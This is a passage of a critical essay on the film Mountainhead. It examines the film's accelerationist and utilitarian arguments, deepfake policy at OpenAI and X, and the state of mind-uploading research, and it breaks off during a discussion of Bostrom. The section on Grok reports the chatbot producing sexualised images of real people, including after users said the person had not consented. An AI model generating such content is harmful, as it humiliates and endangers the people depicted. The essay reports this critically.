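# Accelerationism, transhumanism and utilitarian argument in Jesse Armstrong's film Mountainhead

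## The film, its four characters and the ideas they borrow

*Mountainhead* is a 109-minute satirical film that the American channel HBO first broadcast on 31 May 2025. Jesse Armstrong, the British writer best known for creating HBO's *Succession*, wrote and directed it. It follows four rich tech friends through a weekend in the mountains of Utah while killings, riots and market crashes spread across the world. One of the four has caused the crisis. Over the weekend, he and two of the others persuade themselves to let the crisis continue, then to overthrow governments, and finally to kill the fourth. They draw their reasons from ideas that real Silicon Valley founders and investors have defended in public.

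### The plot

The friends meet at the new house of Hugo Van Yalk (Jason Schwartzman). The name Mountainhead is a play on *The Fountainhead*, the Ayn Rand novel that MacLellan (2025) calls "a bible for technocrats" in *From ‘chunky numbers’ to ‘Decel’*, a glossary of the film's jargon. The others call their host Souper, short for "soup kitchen", because he is worth only $521 million. Apple TV's *Mountainhead* listing puts the four men's joint fortune at $371 billion, of which Souper's share is about 0.14 per cent. He wants the others to invest in Slowzo, his meditation app, and make him a billionaire.

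Venis Parish, or Ven (Cory Michael Smith), is the richest man in the world. He owns Traam, a social network with 4 billion users, and has just given them AI tools for making deepfakes, which are video, images or sound that pass for real recordings. People use the tools to show their enemies committing rape or desecrating holy places, and sectarian killing follows. Berman (2025) points out in *With Mountainhead, the Creator of Succession Targets a Group That's Beyond Satire* that Ven's advisers had warned him of this. He refuses to withdraw the tools, and wants to get out of trouble by buying a company called Bilter.

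Bilter belongs to Jeff Abredazi (Ramy Youssef). Its AI can tell real video from fake, and Jeff wants to keep it from Ven. He also profits from waiting, because investors will pay more for Bilter as the crisis worsens. During the weekend his fortune overtakes that of Randall Garrett (Steve Carell), the oldest of the group.

Randall, a venture capitalist whom the younger men call Papa Bear, was Ven's first investor. His cancer has come back and doctors cannot cure it. When his oncologist says he thinks the right treatment could give him another five to fifteen years, Randall insults him and leaves him on an airport tarmac. Randall wants to outlive the disease by having his mind copied into a computer, and he presses Ven to say how soon that will be possible. He believes his survival depends on Traam growing quickly.

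The friends have agreed to do no business over the weekend, but they soon break the agreement. The US President phones Ven to ask for limits on Traam, and Ven refuses. Ven, Randall and Souper then start planning coups against weakened governments. Jeff privately proposes to Randall that they take Traam away from Ven and accept the safeguards the US government wants. Randall takes this as a threat to his life and tells the other two, and the three decide to kill Jeff. Neither the coups nor the murder succeeds.

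### The ideas, and who voices them

Ven and Randall are both techno-optimists, meaning they see new technology as the main source of human progress and think people should build it with few restraints. Accelerationism, in the Silicon Valley sense, goes further and holds that technology should advance as fast as possible. Its best-known recent form is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose followers call anyone who wants to slow down a "decel", short for decelerationist. Ven practises accelerationism by leaving his tools on and telling everyone to adapt, while Randall makes the theoretical case for it. In *The Real Life Tech Execs That Inspired Jesse Armstrong’s Mountainhead*, written for TIME magazine, Chow describes Randall as a staunch accelerationist who wants American companies to outrun China and expects a utopia of health and productivity to follow.

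Randall is also the group's transhumanist. Transhumanists think that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, including ageing and death. Randall clings to the hope of mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer, which the characters call going post-human. In an interview for *Jesse Armstrong Finds Sympathy for ‘Rich Assholes’ in Mountainhead*, Carell said that Randall is afraid of death and thinks he has found a way to cheat it, and so makes decisions "at the expense, basically, of the rest of the world".

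The characters draw on two older moral theories when they discuss killing. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. Deontology, most closely associated with Immanuel Kant, holds that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. The two theories conflict in the textbook case where killing one innocent person would benefit many others. Chow notes that Randall uses both to justify the murder. That ought to make a listener suspicious of at least one of the justifications.

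Effective altruism and longtermism also influence the film closely, though less visibly. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find out how to do the most good. Longtermism, which developed largely within that movement, is the view that improving the long-run future, which may contain a vast number of people, is a key moral priority. The conspirators think on that scale when, according to Hypebeast's *Welcome to ‘Mountainhead’* (2025), they tell one another that Jeff stands in the way of humanity's evolution.

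Jeff is the one who objects to the harms Traam is doing, and he is willing to work with the government. Of the four, he is closest to the people in the real industry who worry about AI safety. But Youssef, who plays him, told Hypebeast that Jeff's chief concern is his own well-being and net worth. Armstrong said in Michigan Public's *'Succession' creator's new moguls are tech gods gazing down from 'Mountainhead'* that, on one level, Jeff is "the worst" of them, because he could help to stop the violence and does not. Armstrong added that Jeff has a real reason to hesitate, since he cannot be sure that Ven would use Bilter well. Souper holds no position that would lose him an investor.

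Effective altruists and accelerationists are often opponents in real life, though a viewer could easily come away thinking that all these doctrines belong to one creed. Many effective altruists count an AI catastrophe among the worst dangers ahead and want developers to go carefully, while accelerationists argue that going slowly is the greater risk. *The Accelerationists* (2025), from the podcast series The Last Invention, traces e/acc to a reaction against effective altruism. The introduction to *Nathan Labenz on recent AI breakthroughs*, an interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, refers to a "growing rift" between the accelerationist and AI safety camps. *Effective obfuscation*, an essay by the critic Molly White in Citation Needed, gives the quarrel less weight and treats both movements as a "thin philosophical veneer" over the industry's usual impulses.

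Randall combines views that few real people hold together. He wants technology to go faster, as an accelerationist does, and he weighs lives against one another in a way that critics of effective altruism would recognise. This could be a mistake in the writing, or an accurate picture of a man who takes up whichever argument gets him what he wants. Armstrong's account of his research supports the second reading.

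### How Armstrong learned the language

Armstrong's research began with his 2023 review of Michael Lewis's *Going Infinite* for the *Times Literary Supplement*. The book is about Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who went to prison for fraud. Bankman-Fried had discovered effective altruism as a student, and according to the UNC School of Government's *Book Review*, the movement encouraged him to make as much money as possible. Prospect's review of the book adds that both his parents were self-declared utilitarians and that Lewis portrays a man who formed all his opinions "from first principles". The phrase means reasoning from basic premises and ignoring custom. In the film, the characters shout it at one another whenever they want to reopen a question.

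Armstrong then read Ashlee Vance's biography of Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and profiles of the venture capitalists Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. He also read about Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Sam Altman of OpenAI, he told the columnist Michelle Goldberg, whose article appeared on Portside as *HBO’s ‘Mountainhead,’ From the Creator of ‘Succession,’ a Delicious Satire*. He then listened to podcasts, including Lex Fridman's interviews and *All-In*, which is popular with venture capitalists. One of its hosts, the investor David Sacks, was by then advising the White House on cryptocurrency.

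Armstrong mainly took a manner of speaking from all this. "I couldn't get their tone of voice out of my head," he told Pickard (2025) in *Peak TV*. In the Motion Picture Association's *Peak Performance*, he said that what he heard in that tone included confidence, power and "consequentialism". Consequentialism is the family of moral theories, including utilitarianism, that judge an act only by its results. He first imagined a single voice of great philosophical certainty, then split it into four characters as he noticed how much the people he was listening to differed. The characters use so much jargon that Schwartzman asked him for a glossary.

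Armstrong was less interested in the content of the philosophy. He told Hypebeast that for such men the great philosophers are "another set of brand names to be surrounded by", and that it mattered little to him whether the brand was Hegel or the Stoics. A man who believes he is reasoning from first principles, whatever he happens to want, likes to have famous thinkers on his side. Berman sees the same habit in Randall, who misreads philosophers from Plato to Nietzsche in ways that suit him. Armstrong therefore did not set out to write a fair statement of utilitarianism or transhumanism.

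Armstrong made the film quickly. The idea came in November 2024, and he took it to Casey Bloys, the head of HBO, in December according to Pickard or in January according to the Motion Picture Association. He wrote the script in January and February 2025, some of it in the back of vans while scouting for a house, as technology leaders were gathering around Donald Trump's second inauguration. Filming took 22 days that spring, mostly or entirely in March. It was just ending when Warner Bros. Discovery announced the broadcast date in *HBO Original Film MOUNTAINHEAD, Written And Directed By Jesse Armstrong*. Armstrong finished the picture and sound about two weeks before the premiere.

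Armstrong made *Mountainhead* quickly on purpose. He told Sky News that he wanted to be in the same mood as his audience (Spencer, 2025). As a result, the film reflects ideas that were circulating in Silicon Valley in the winter of 2024–25, when several of the men who held them had just come close to political power.

### The real people behind the characters

Armstrong described his characters to Chow as "Frankenstein monsters with limbs sewn together". He started from four types (a father, a dynamo, a usurper and a hanger-on) and gave each one pieces of several real careers. Chow then suggested whose careers they were.

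| Character | Type | Chow's matches |
|---|---|---|
| Ven | Dynamo | Musk, for his wealth and his longing for space; Zuckerberg, for the giant platform; Altman, for releasing AI quickly |
| Randall | Father | Andreessen, for his accelerationism; Thiel, for his early stake in Facebook and his hatred of death; Bankman-Fried, for his moral reasoning; the anti-democratic writer Curtis Yarvin, for his language |
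| Jeff | Usurper | Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose critics accuse them of giving up principles to compete |
| Souper | Hanger-on | Jack Dorsey, a founder of Twitter, but only for his interest in meditation |

Armstrong confirmed much less than this. He declined to answer Chow's specific questions about who inspired which character, but said that "all of those people" had featured in his research and volunteered that there were "bits of Andreessen and David Sacks" in the film. He told Spencer that there were no "direct map-ons", but that viewers would recognise Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman across the different characters. So there is good evidence that he used these people as material, but he gave hardly any that a particular character stands for a particular person.

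Critics proposed these pairings, and some are better supported than others. Chow, Goldberg and Berman all see Thiel in Randall, and Goldberg also sees Andreessen in him. Chow suggests that Jeff resembles the heads of the AI laboratories, but this is a looser fit, because Hassabis and Amodei build the most advanced AI systems themselves, whereas Jeff's product defends against someone else's.

### What Armstrong says he meant

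Armstrong told Chow that he had not intended a wholly negative portrait of technology leaders or of AI, though he admitted that some of his own anxieties had probably got in. In *Jesse Armstrong Finds Sympathy for ‘Rich Assholes’ in Mountainhead*, he spoke with some sympathy of the real people involved. He thinks many people go into AI with a genuine sense of responsibility, but that there is so much money in the field, and regulation lags so far behind, that keeping a clear head becomes "almost an inhuman task".

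Armstrong's unease comes partly from AI leaders' own predictions. People in the industry share estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI brings about a catastrophe. Armstrong described to Chow someone who knows the technology better than anyone and sees a one-in-five chance that it will wipe out humanity, though he did not say whose estimate he had in mind. He added that such people are among the optimists, which he found "legitimately quite unnerving".

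His other worry is about trust. He accepts these leaders' view that they know more than the public about a technology that is changing everyone's life. He said in the Michigan Public interview that the rest of us can do little except hope that they have humanity's interests at heart. This complaint is milder than the one the film makes on its surface, where the four men are plainly unfit for anyone's trust, and it would apply even to competent, well-meaning leaders.

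### Reception and later films

By the Wednesday after the premiere, 1.3 million people had watched *Mountainhead*, according to Warner Bros. Discovery figures in The Daily Beast's *‘Succession’ Creator’s Newest Project Becomes Most-Watched HBO Original Film*. That was the largest audience for an HBO film since *Bad Education* in 2020, though the last episode of *Succession* had drawn 2.9 million. In late November 2026, Rotten Tomatoes' *Mountainhead* page showed 73% approval from 97 critics and 27% from more than 500 viewers, whose main complaints were a dull story and unlikeable characters. Metacritic, which averages critics' scores, gave the film 66 out of 100.

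Later films name the founders they depict. Pandey (2026), in *Silicon Valley's horror shows*, counted four for autumn 2026: *The Social Reckoning*, on Zuckerberg; the documentary *Musk*; *You Can See Everything*, on Elizabeth Holmes of the failed blood-testing company Theranos; and *Artificial*, a drama about Altman due on Christmas Day. Altman has seen the trailer for *Artificial* and, according to Sottile (2026) in *Hollywood turns on big tech*, thinks it looks terrible.

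## The accelerationist case for leaving the deepfake tools on

Ven could stop the deepfakes by withdrawing Traam's video tools, though that would cost him billions. He could also use Bilter to flag the fakes, but Jeff will not sell it. So he leaves the tools running. Carnegie Council's *Ethics on Film* (2025) lists the consequences: something like civil war over ethnic grievances in India and Armenia, shootings over minor disagreements in the American Midwest, and the assassination of the mayor of Paris. Kalder (2025), reviewing the film for UnHerd, adds riots in Libya. Ven and Randall offer several reasons for letting this continue, and most resemble something a real technologist has published.

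### Ven's and Randall's arguments

Ven's best argument is that people will learn. When the first cinema audiences thought the train on the screen was real, he says, the answer was not to stop making films. The story is about the Lumière brothers' film of a train pulling into La Ciotat station, first shown to the public in 1896. It is probably a legend. In *Lumière's Arrival of the Train* (2004), the film historian Martin Loiperdinger explained that he had looked for reports of a panic from the time and found none.

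The analogy would be weak even if the story were true. Anyone who ducked at the sight of the train found out within seconds that it was not there, whereas someone in a divided town who sees a convincing video of his neighbours committing a massacre may need days to find out that it never happened. He may join a mob in the meantime. People do grow warier of a new medium, but Ven needs them to do so before fake videos lead them to kill one another.

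Wariness also has a drawback. Once people know that any video may be fake, the guilty can dismiss real ones, an advantage that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. Ven exploits it. According to Kalder, he sometimes dismisses the images as fakes and sometimes calls them a necessary stage of learning. The two excuses are hard to reconcile, because the second assumes that the crisis is real.

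WhatsApp faced a similar choice in 2018, when mobs in India killed people they took for child kidnappers after rumours spread on the service. The BBC reported that one of the videos being shared was a child-safety film from Karachi with its ending cut off. WhatsApp responded by stopping users in India from forwarding a message to more than five chats at once. Ven could slow sharing in the same way without Jeff's permission.

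Ven also thinks his tools will bring enemies together. He imagines an Israeli child making a silly image, a Palestinian child seeing it, and the two finding that they are not so different. In Review Online remarks that he believes this "for no particular reason". One possible reason is that, as psychologists have often found, contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice. But Gordon Allport, who set out the idea in 1954, expected contact to work best where people meet as equals and cooperate towards a shared goal. A passing joke on a social network provides little of that, and the same network is showing its users videos of invented atrocities.

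As the violence grows, Ven appeals to history. "You can't halt a slave revolt halfway," he says in a line that Carnegie Council quotes, and he treats the slaughter as a normal feature of a paradigm shift. The comparison has some merit, since people who abandon an uprising may suffer reprisals and gain nothing. But slaves revolt against their owners, while Traam's users are killing each other and have not asked for the new era Ven has in mind. At one point he even questions whether other people exist, a doubt that would make his other arguments unnecessary if he truly believed they did not.

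Randall talks of "creative destruction" while he encourages coups and power cuts around the world. The economist Joseph Schumpeter made the phrase famous in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He used it to describe how new products and methods continually drive out old ones from inside the economy, as railways drove out stagecoaches. Firms die and workers lose their jobs, but the new thing wins because it is cheaper or better. Randall has no product that could replace a government or a power station. He is enthusiastic because he and his friends are looking for ways to profit from the crisis. The public radio station WBHM quotes him as saying, "That's why I'm so excited about these atrocities!"

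### Jeff's objections and his price

Jeff makes the most direct case against Ven. He tells Ven that he has "inflamed a volatile situation" and that people are using his "unfalsifiable deep-fakes" to promote genocidal attacks, sectarian division and fraud. According to Doux Reviews' *Movie Review*, the others call Jeff a decel when he suggests that the world might keep nation-states and human bodies for a while longer.

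He is right about the harm, but he also admits that his billions come from suffering that his friends have enabled. He therefore has a reason to keep objecting without doing anything more.

Jeff's behaviour also bears on techno-optimism, because Bilter is what a techno-optimist would predict, a technology that solves a problem caused by another technology. In a competitive market, its soaring price would attract rival sellers and then fall. But Jeff appears to own the only detector that works, so he can keep withholding it for as long as he likes.

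### Andreessen's manifesto

Outside the film, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) is the best-known case for speed. Andreessen argues that people need economic growth to live well, and that population and natural resources can't supply it forever, so it has to come from technology. He thinks markets direct technology better than planners do, because buyers and sellers know things that a central office can't. He says AI will speed all this up and could prevent deaths from pandemics, car crashes and many other causes. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls the deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

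Part of this argument is sound. If a medical AI would save 100,000 lives a year, a needless six-month delay would lead to about 50,000 avoidable deaths, and regulators ought to take that seriously. But anyone who counts the deaths caused by delay must also count those caused by haste, which Andreessen does not do. The argument also covers only technology that saves lives. Switching off a video generator delays no cure, so the argument doesn't support Ven's case unless Traam's growth really will lead to mind uploading, as Randall hopes.

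The film follows the manifesto closely in one respect, its contempt for caution. Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and he includes "trust and safety" among the names for those ideas. The industry ordinarily uses that term for the work of keeping abuse off a platform, which is presumably what the advisers who warned Ven about his tools were doing.

In other respects the manifesto counts against Ven and Randall. Andreessen denies being a utopian, and says that people should test ideas empirically and expect change to come at the margin. He prefers money to force for getting people to cooperate. He says the ultimate moral defence of markets is that they give peaceful work to people who would otherwise raise armies, whereas Randall spends the weekend planning coups. Andreessen also lists monopolies among his enemies, and Ven's network, with 4 billion users, is close to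 being one.

Andreessen does share one weakness with Ven. He relies on customers to discipline a bad seller by going elsewhere, but a product can hurt people who never bought it. The mayor of Paris, for example, could not have saved himself by closing his Traam account. This is a standard economic argument for regulation, and the manifesto does not adequately answer it. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* adds that he has a motive for wanting markets alone to decide how society uses technology, since markets give venture capitalists like him more say than most people.

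### The founding e/acc posts

The founders of e/acc argue more abstractly. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as Beff Jezos, announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Soon afterwards he and a colleague set out its reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and use more energy, and that this tendency has produced life, then intelligence, then capitalism. In their view, a civilisation adapts best when its members try many different things. They say regulators, who have only crude models of a system far too complex to predict, reduce this variety by imposing rules, so society should let the system "dynamically adapt by itself".

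This is Ven's "people will adapt" on a larger scale, but a system can adapt by losing some of its parts. Natural selection, which Verdon and his colleague take as a model, improves a population because its less fit members leave fewer descendants. Civilisation might therefore come out of the Traam crisis stronger without this helping the people harmed in Armenia. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* identifies a more basic problem: Verdon infers what people ought to do from what the universe does, and the inference does not hold.

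The point about regulators' ignorance is more persuasive, but Ven cannot make much use of it, because he only has to notice what his own product is doing, not predict the course of civilisation. The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also warn that top-down control copes badly with corruption at the top of the hierarchy, which applies to Ven, since he sets the rules for 4 billion people.

Verdon and his allies are milder than the men in the film. The New Atlantis reports that he and another pseudonymous founder, Bayeslord, have repeatedly said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare and object only to letting fear guide innovation. White complains in Citation Needed that a follower of e/acc can use it to justify nearly anything. Ven and Randall use accelerationism in roughly this way, so the film portrays the doctrine's possible followers more fairly than its founders.

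### Altman and gradual release

The closest real counterpart to Ven's argument is Sam Altman's, though he would probably reject the comparison. In his 2023 essay for OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he proposed releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems, an approach OpenAI calls iterative deployment. He argued that gradual change gives people time to understand AI and governments time to regulate it while the stakes are fairly low. He attached conditions to this approach, saying that OpenAI would become more cautious as its systems grew more capable and would change its plans significantly if the balance between the benefits and harms of release shifted. He also wanted public standards for when a developer should withdraw a model.

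In October 2025, about four months after the film's premiere, Altman applied the idea to deepfakes. OpenAI had just launched Sora 2, an app that makes realistic video. In *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, a podcast from Andreessen's investment firm a16z, Altman said it was important to "give society a taste of what's coming", because video models that can "deepfake anyone" would soon be everywhere. He expected this to be mostly great, after some adjustment. He also expected "some really bad stuff to happen" because of AI, as it had with earlier technologies, and said society would develop guardrails. Bill Peebles of OpenAI made a similar case in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, saying the company did not want to be "dropping bombshells on the world".

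Ven accepts Altman's conclusion without his conditions. He gives 4 billion people tools for making near-perfect fakes, all at once, and changes nothing when evidence of harm arrives. OpenAI did make changes. WBUR (2025) describes fake Sora interviews about food stamps that Fox News at first covered as real, and so many fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that OpenAI banned his likeness two weeks after the launch. The company says it has since tightened its rules.

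This record supports Altman only in part. OpenAI learned from its mistakes, but those mistakes hurt other people, including King's family, who had not agreed to take part. Altman also assumes that tools like Sora will spread soon whatever his company does. If a release by a leading company makes its rivals hurry, society gets less time to adjust. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promises to err on the side of caution under uncertainty and to relax limits as evidence comes in, but OpenAI released Sora 2 before adding some of its limits.

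### Accelerationism in politics

By the time Armstrong was writing the script, impatience with AI safety had reached the White House. In February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". But accelerationists lost a fight in Congress that July, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

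Fear of China has become one of their main arguments, as it is one of Randall's. In the October podcast Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, said that early restrictions would damage America while China went ahead without them, and Altman agreed that falling behind would be "extremely dangerous". Altman still wanted careful safety tests, but only for models with extremely superhuman abilities, so the tests would not cover a tool like Traam's. On New Year's Day, Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) reissued a 2023 podcast episode, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, so they evidently still stand by the argument.

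### Grok, a real case

In the same month, a real social network, Elon Musk's X, was in something like Traam's position. Its users can ask for pictures from Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation after reports that people were using Grok to undress others in photographs and to make sexualised images of children. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) gives the maximum fine as the greater of £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue. X put the responsibility on its users and warned that those who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

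xAI did then act, though not very effectively. In January it announced limits on explicit images of real people. In February Reuters found that Grok was still making them, even when users told it that the person had not consented, according to InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026). In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform.

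One of the targets was Jess Asato, a Labour MP who had criticised Musk and Grok in public. Users made sexualised fakes of her, including a video in which someone drugs her with chloroform. Her lawyers say xAI deliberately placed no limits in Grok's instructions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. Asato wants a court to make xAI build in permanent safeguards, in a case that tests whether an AI company is liable for what its system produces (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

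Ofcom has moved slowly. In September Ofcom (2026) told technology firms they had only weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In October, nine months after opening its Grok investigation, Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on it. On the same occasion it told X that it was still worried about illegal hate and terrorist content, despite faster responses to complaints, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

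Musk's company therefore did more than Ven does, and it faced a regulator with real powers. The harm was also different, because the video of Asato can humiliate or frighten her even if nobody believes it. She would be no better off if audiences became perfectly sceptical, as Ven expects them to. Bilter would not help her either, since it could only confirm that the video is fake. Armstrong missed this form of abuse because he built his crisis around deception.

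### Does the film look down on crowds?

Kalder objects to how the film handles deception. He finds an "aristocratic horror at the febrile mob" in its first half and considers this a thoroughly conventional criticism of AI. If Kalder is right, Armstrong shares his billionaires' low opinion of ordinary people and assumes they will turn violent after seeing a video.

Research gives this objection some support. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed Americans fake videos of invented political scandals. A large minority believed them, but people were about as likely to believe the same stories in text or audio. Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) and found that most people see little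 false and inflammatory content, while a narrow fringe who go looking for it see most of it. On this evidence, better video tools would probably not drive much of the world to violence in a weekend.

A smaller version of the crisis remains plausible. A few hundred people are enough for a riot, and the mobs in India formed without AI. Budak and colleagues also warned that researchers have little data from outside the United States and Western Europe, where the harms may be worse. Armstrong sets much of the film's violence in such places. An experiment with a few clips cannot show the effect of thousands of convincing fakes during a real outbreak of killing.

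According to In Review Online, Ven is not entirely sure that his own AI didn't generate the footage of worldwide chaos. Although he owns the tools, he cannot tell what is real any better than the people he is prepared to let die.

Kalder has a stronger argument about the remedy. He fears that whoever controls what AI may show people will have unprecedented power to distort reality, and he cites an AI system with guardrails that depicted America's Founding Fathers as black. The comparison is loose, because Bilter labels videos rather than making them. But a company that told 4 billion people which videos to believe would have similar power, and Jeff has good reason not to want Ven to own it.

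## Mind uploading and the calculation that justifies killing Jeff

Randall's reason for wanting Traam to grow is more personal than Ven's. He hopes to upload his mind before his cancer kills him. Walsh (2025), in *Jesse Armstrong's Mountainhead*, quotes his hope that Ven "could get us post-human in five" years, which is Ven's best case according to In Review Online. Ven also promises that Randall will be the first person uploaded, as Mullally (2025) notes in *Mountainhead spoiler review*. Randall therefore sees Jeff's plan to remove Ven as a plan to let him die.

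Randall's own dates don't quite justify his panic. If Ven is right about when uploading will arrive, and the oncologist who offered Randall five to fifteen more years is also right, ordinary medicine could keep Randall alive until then, even if Jeff delayed uploading for a while.

### Real attempts to escape death

Peter Thiel, one of the men Chow sees in Randall, has complained for years about the "inevitability of death" and hopes for "super-duper medical treatments". In 2006 he pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, which funds research on ageing. He has also signed up for cryonics, the freezing of a body after death in case doctors can later revive it. In 2023 he told the journalist Bari Weiss that he did not necessarily expect it to work, a doubt Randall would find hard to admit.

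MacLellan describes Nectome as a real startup with a mission to upload minds and a waiting list of clients. Its proposed service was closer to embalming, using chemicals to preserve brains so that people in the future might recover the memories in them. The process is fatal and has to begin while the client is alive and under anaesthetic. MIT Technology Review reported in 2018 that Sam Altman had paid $10,000 to join the list and assumed that his brain would one day be uploaded.

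A man with Randall's beliefs could do the same. If he had his brain preserved, a delay at Traam would only lengthen his time in storage. Preservation may well fail, but Ven may also be unable to keep his promise.

### How far brain emulation has got

Researchers are a long way from copying a human mind. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons and colleagues divide the task into three parts: recording what a brain does, mapping how its cells connect, and building a working model from the results. Mapping has advanced fastest. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned that map into a computer model and used it to predict which neurons control feeding and grooming. But their model treats the neurons as nearly identical simple units and does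 not learn, so it is useful for studying flies but is not a full emulation of a fly's brain.

In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Researchers had to cut the tissue into more than 25,000 slices to make it. A human brain has more than a million times that volume and about 86 billion neurons. Even a complete map would leave out much of what the cells do. Biologists have had a wiring map of a worm with only 302 neurons since 1986, but in 2025 they still could not reproduce all of its behaviour.

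AI already does much of the tracing of neurons through brain images, and better AI could speed up the field considerably, so it would be rash to rule out uploading before any particular date. Still, nothing in this research supports Ven's five-year timeline. It is also unclear why a social network's growth should matter much. Traam can supply money and computing power, but researchers also need ways to scan a whole human brain and learn how each cell behaves.

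Successful uploading might not save Randall either. If a machine scans his brain and runs a copy, the copy may remember being Randall while he dies of cancer. Philosophers disagree about whether that counts as survival. David Chalmers has suggested that replacing a brain's neurons gradually would be safer than copying them all at once. The question matters far more to Randall than to the trillions of people he claims to speak for, because most of them would begin life as uploads and have no earlier self that could die.

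### From a placeholder to a murder

Randall tells the others that they need a plan to kill Jeff. When Souper challenges him, in the dialogue Walsh quotes, he says that "killing Jeff" is "just a placeholder" and that he obviously doesn't mean it literally. Calling it a placeholder lets the three men discuss a murder before any of them has to propose it. They also use a business phrase for the killing, "disrupting the blood".

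They then test the idea by first principles and, according to In Review Online, find that the best course is to kill Jeff. Reasoning about murder from first principles should include a premise about when a person may kill, but Randall mostly describes Jeff instead. He says that Jeff "wants to stop the future" and to stop "a new world from being born". Jeff wants new management and some safeguards at one company, but if Randall's description were true, killing him might look like defending everyone who will live in that new world.

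According to Doux Reviews, Randall then brings up moral law, natural law and Kant's imperative, and Souper points out that he is misapplying Kant, but nobody pursues the point. In Review Online describes a joke in the scene in which Randall declares himself a Kantian, Ven replies as if agreeing by praising utilitarianism, and Randall agrees even more fiercely.

The joke depends on the two theories giving opposite answers here. Kant thought people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow, and should never treat a person merely as a means. Randall could not want everyone to follow the principle "kill anyone who delays your cure", since he might be delaying someone else's. He also plans to use Jeff's death as a means of getting his own upload. Randall cites Kant, whose theory forbids the murder, and doesn't notice that the theory he hears in reply is a different one that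 might allow it.

The theories may not always be so far apart. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that Kantians and some consequentialists were climbing the same mountain on different sides. But he meant consequentialists who follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone accepted them, and those rules would not let businessmen kill colleagues over the future of a company.

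Ven's doubt about other people would also ruin a utilitarian argument, which has to count everyone. When he and Randall discuss whether there are "eight billion people as real as us", the answer is "obviously not". It is odder still that they doubt the reality of the people Traam is killing but not of the trillions of future people they are concerned about.

### The sum

According to Doux Reviews, Ven reasons that killing a decelerationist might save billions of potential future lives. Carnegie Council quotes a larger aim, "eternal comfort for trillions". Both versions rely on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

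An example in the London Review of Books shows how this works for charity. A donor has $25,000 and can back a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving all 7 billion people on Earth. On average, the project saves seven lives. Effective altruists put the cost of saving a life by ordinary means at up to $5,000, so saving seven would cost up to $35,000, and the project looks like a bargain.

The same method can be used to justify killing Jeff. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a trillion people could one day live as uploads, and that killing Jeff improves each one's chance of doing so by one in a billion. A trillion divided by a billion is 1,000, so the murder would add 1,000 expected lives and end one.

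The argument depends entirely on the one-in-a-billion figure, which nobody can measure. If the true figure is one in ten trillion, the murder would save a tenth of a life on average, less than the one it takes, so the calculation favours sparing Jeff. The figure may even be negative, because a murder investigation could destroy Traam, or Jeff's engineers could refuse to work for his killers, and uploading would come later or never. Jeff could also use the same calculation to conclude that Ven's recklessness endangers trillions of lives and that he ought to kill Ven.

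The calculation also compares killing Jeff with doing nothing, when it should compare the murder with the best alternative. Jeff has asked for Randall's help in removing Ven, so Randall could refuse and warn Ven, as he does, and then fight Jeff in the boardroom. If the men only want to save 1,000 lives, they could do it for about $5 million at the price in the London Review's example, which is less than 1 per cent of the fortune of Souper, the poorest of them.

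"Eternal" comfort causes a further problem. If a future life lasts for ever and has infinite value, any chance of it also has infinite expected value. Killing Jeff and sparing him therefore both have infinite expected value if each has some chance of leading to that future, and the calculation cannot rank them. Sam Bankman-Fried, who took expected value unusually seriously, admitted in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022) that he had no good answer to infinities.

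### What a delay would cost

Jeff's plan would probably delay uploading rather than prevent it. Randall could die in the meantime, so for him a delay may have the same result as prevention. Most of the trillions of future people in his calculation would only start their lives later, but he reasons as if they faced the same deadline he does.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the losses from delay more seriously than this in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He imagined a civilisation spread across the nearby galaxies, with minds running on computers. He estimated that each second of delay in reaching that state loses about 10^29 potential lives. A reader who considered only this estimate might well side with Randall.

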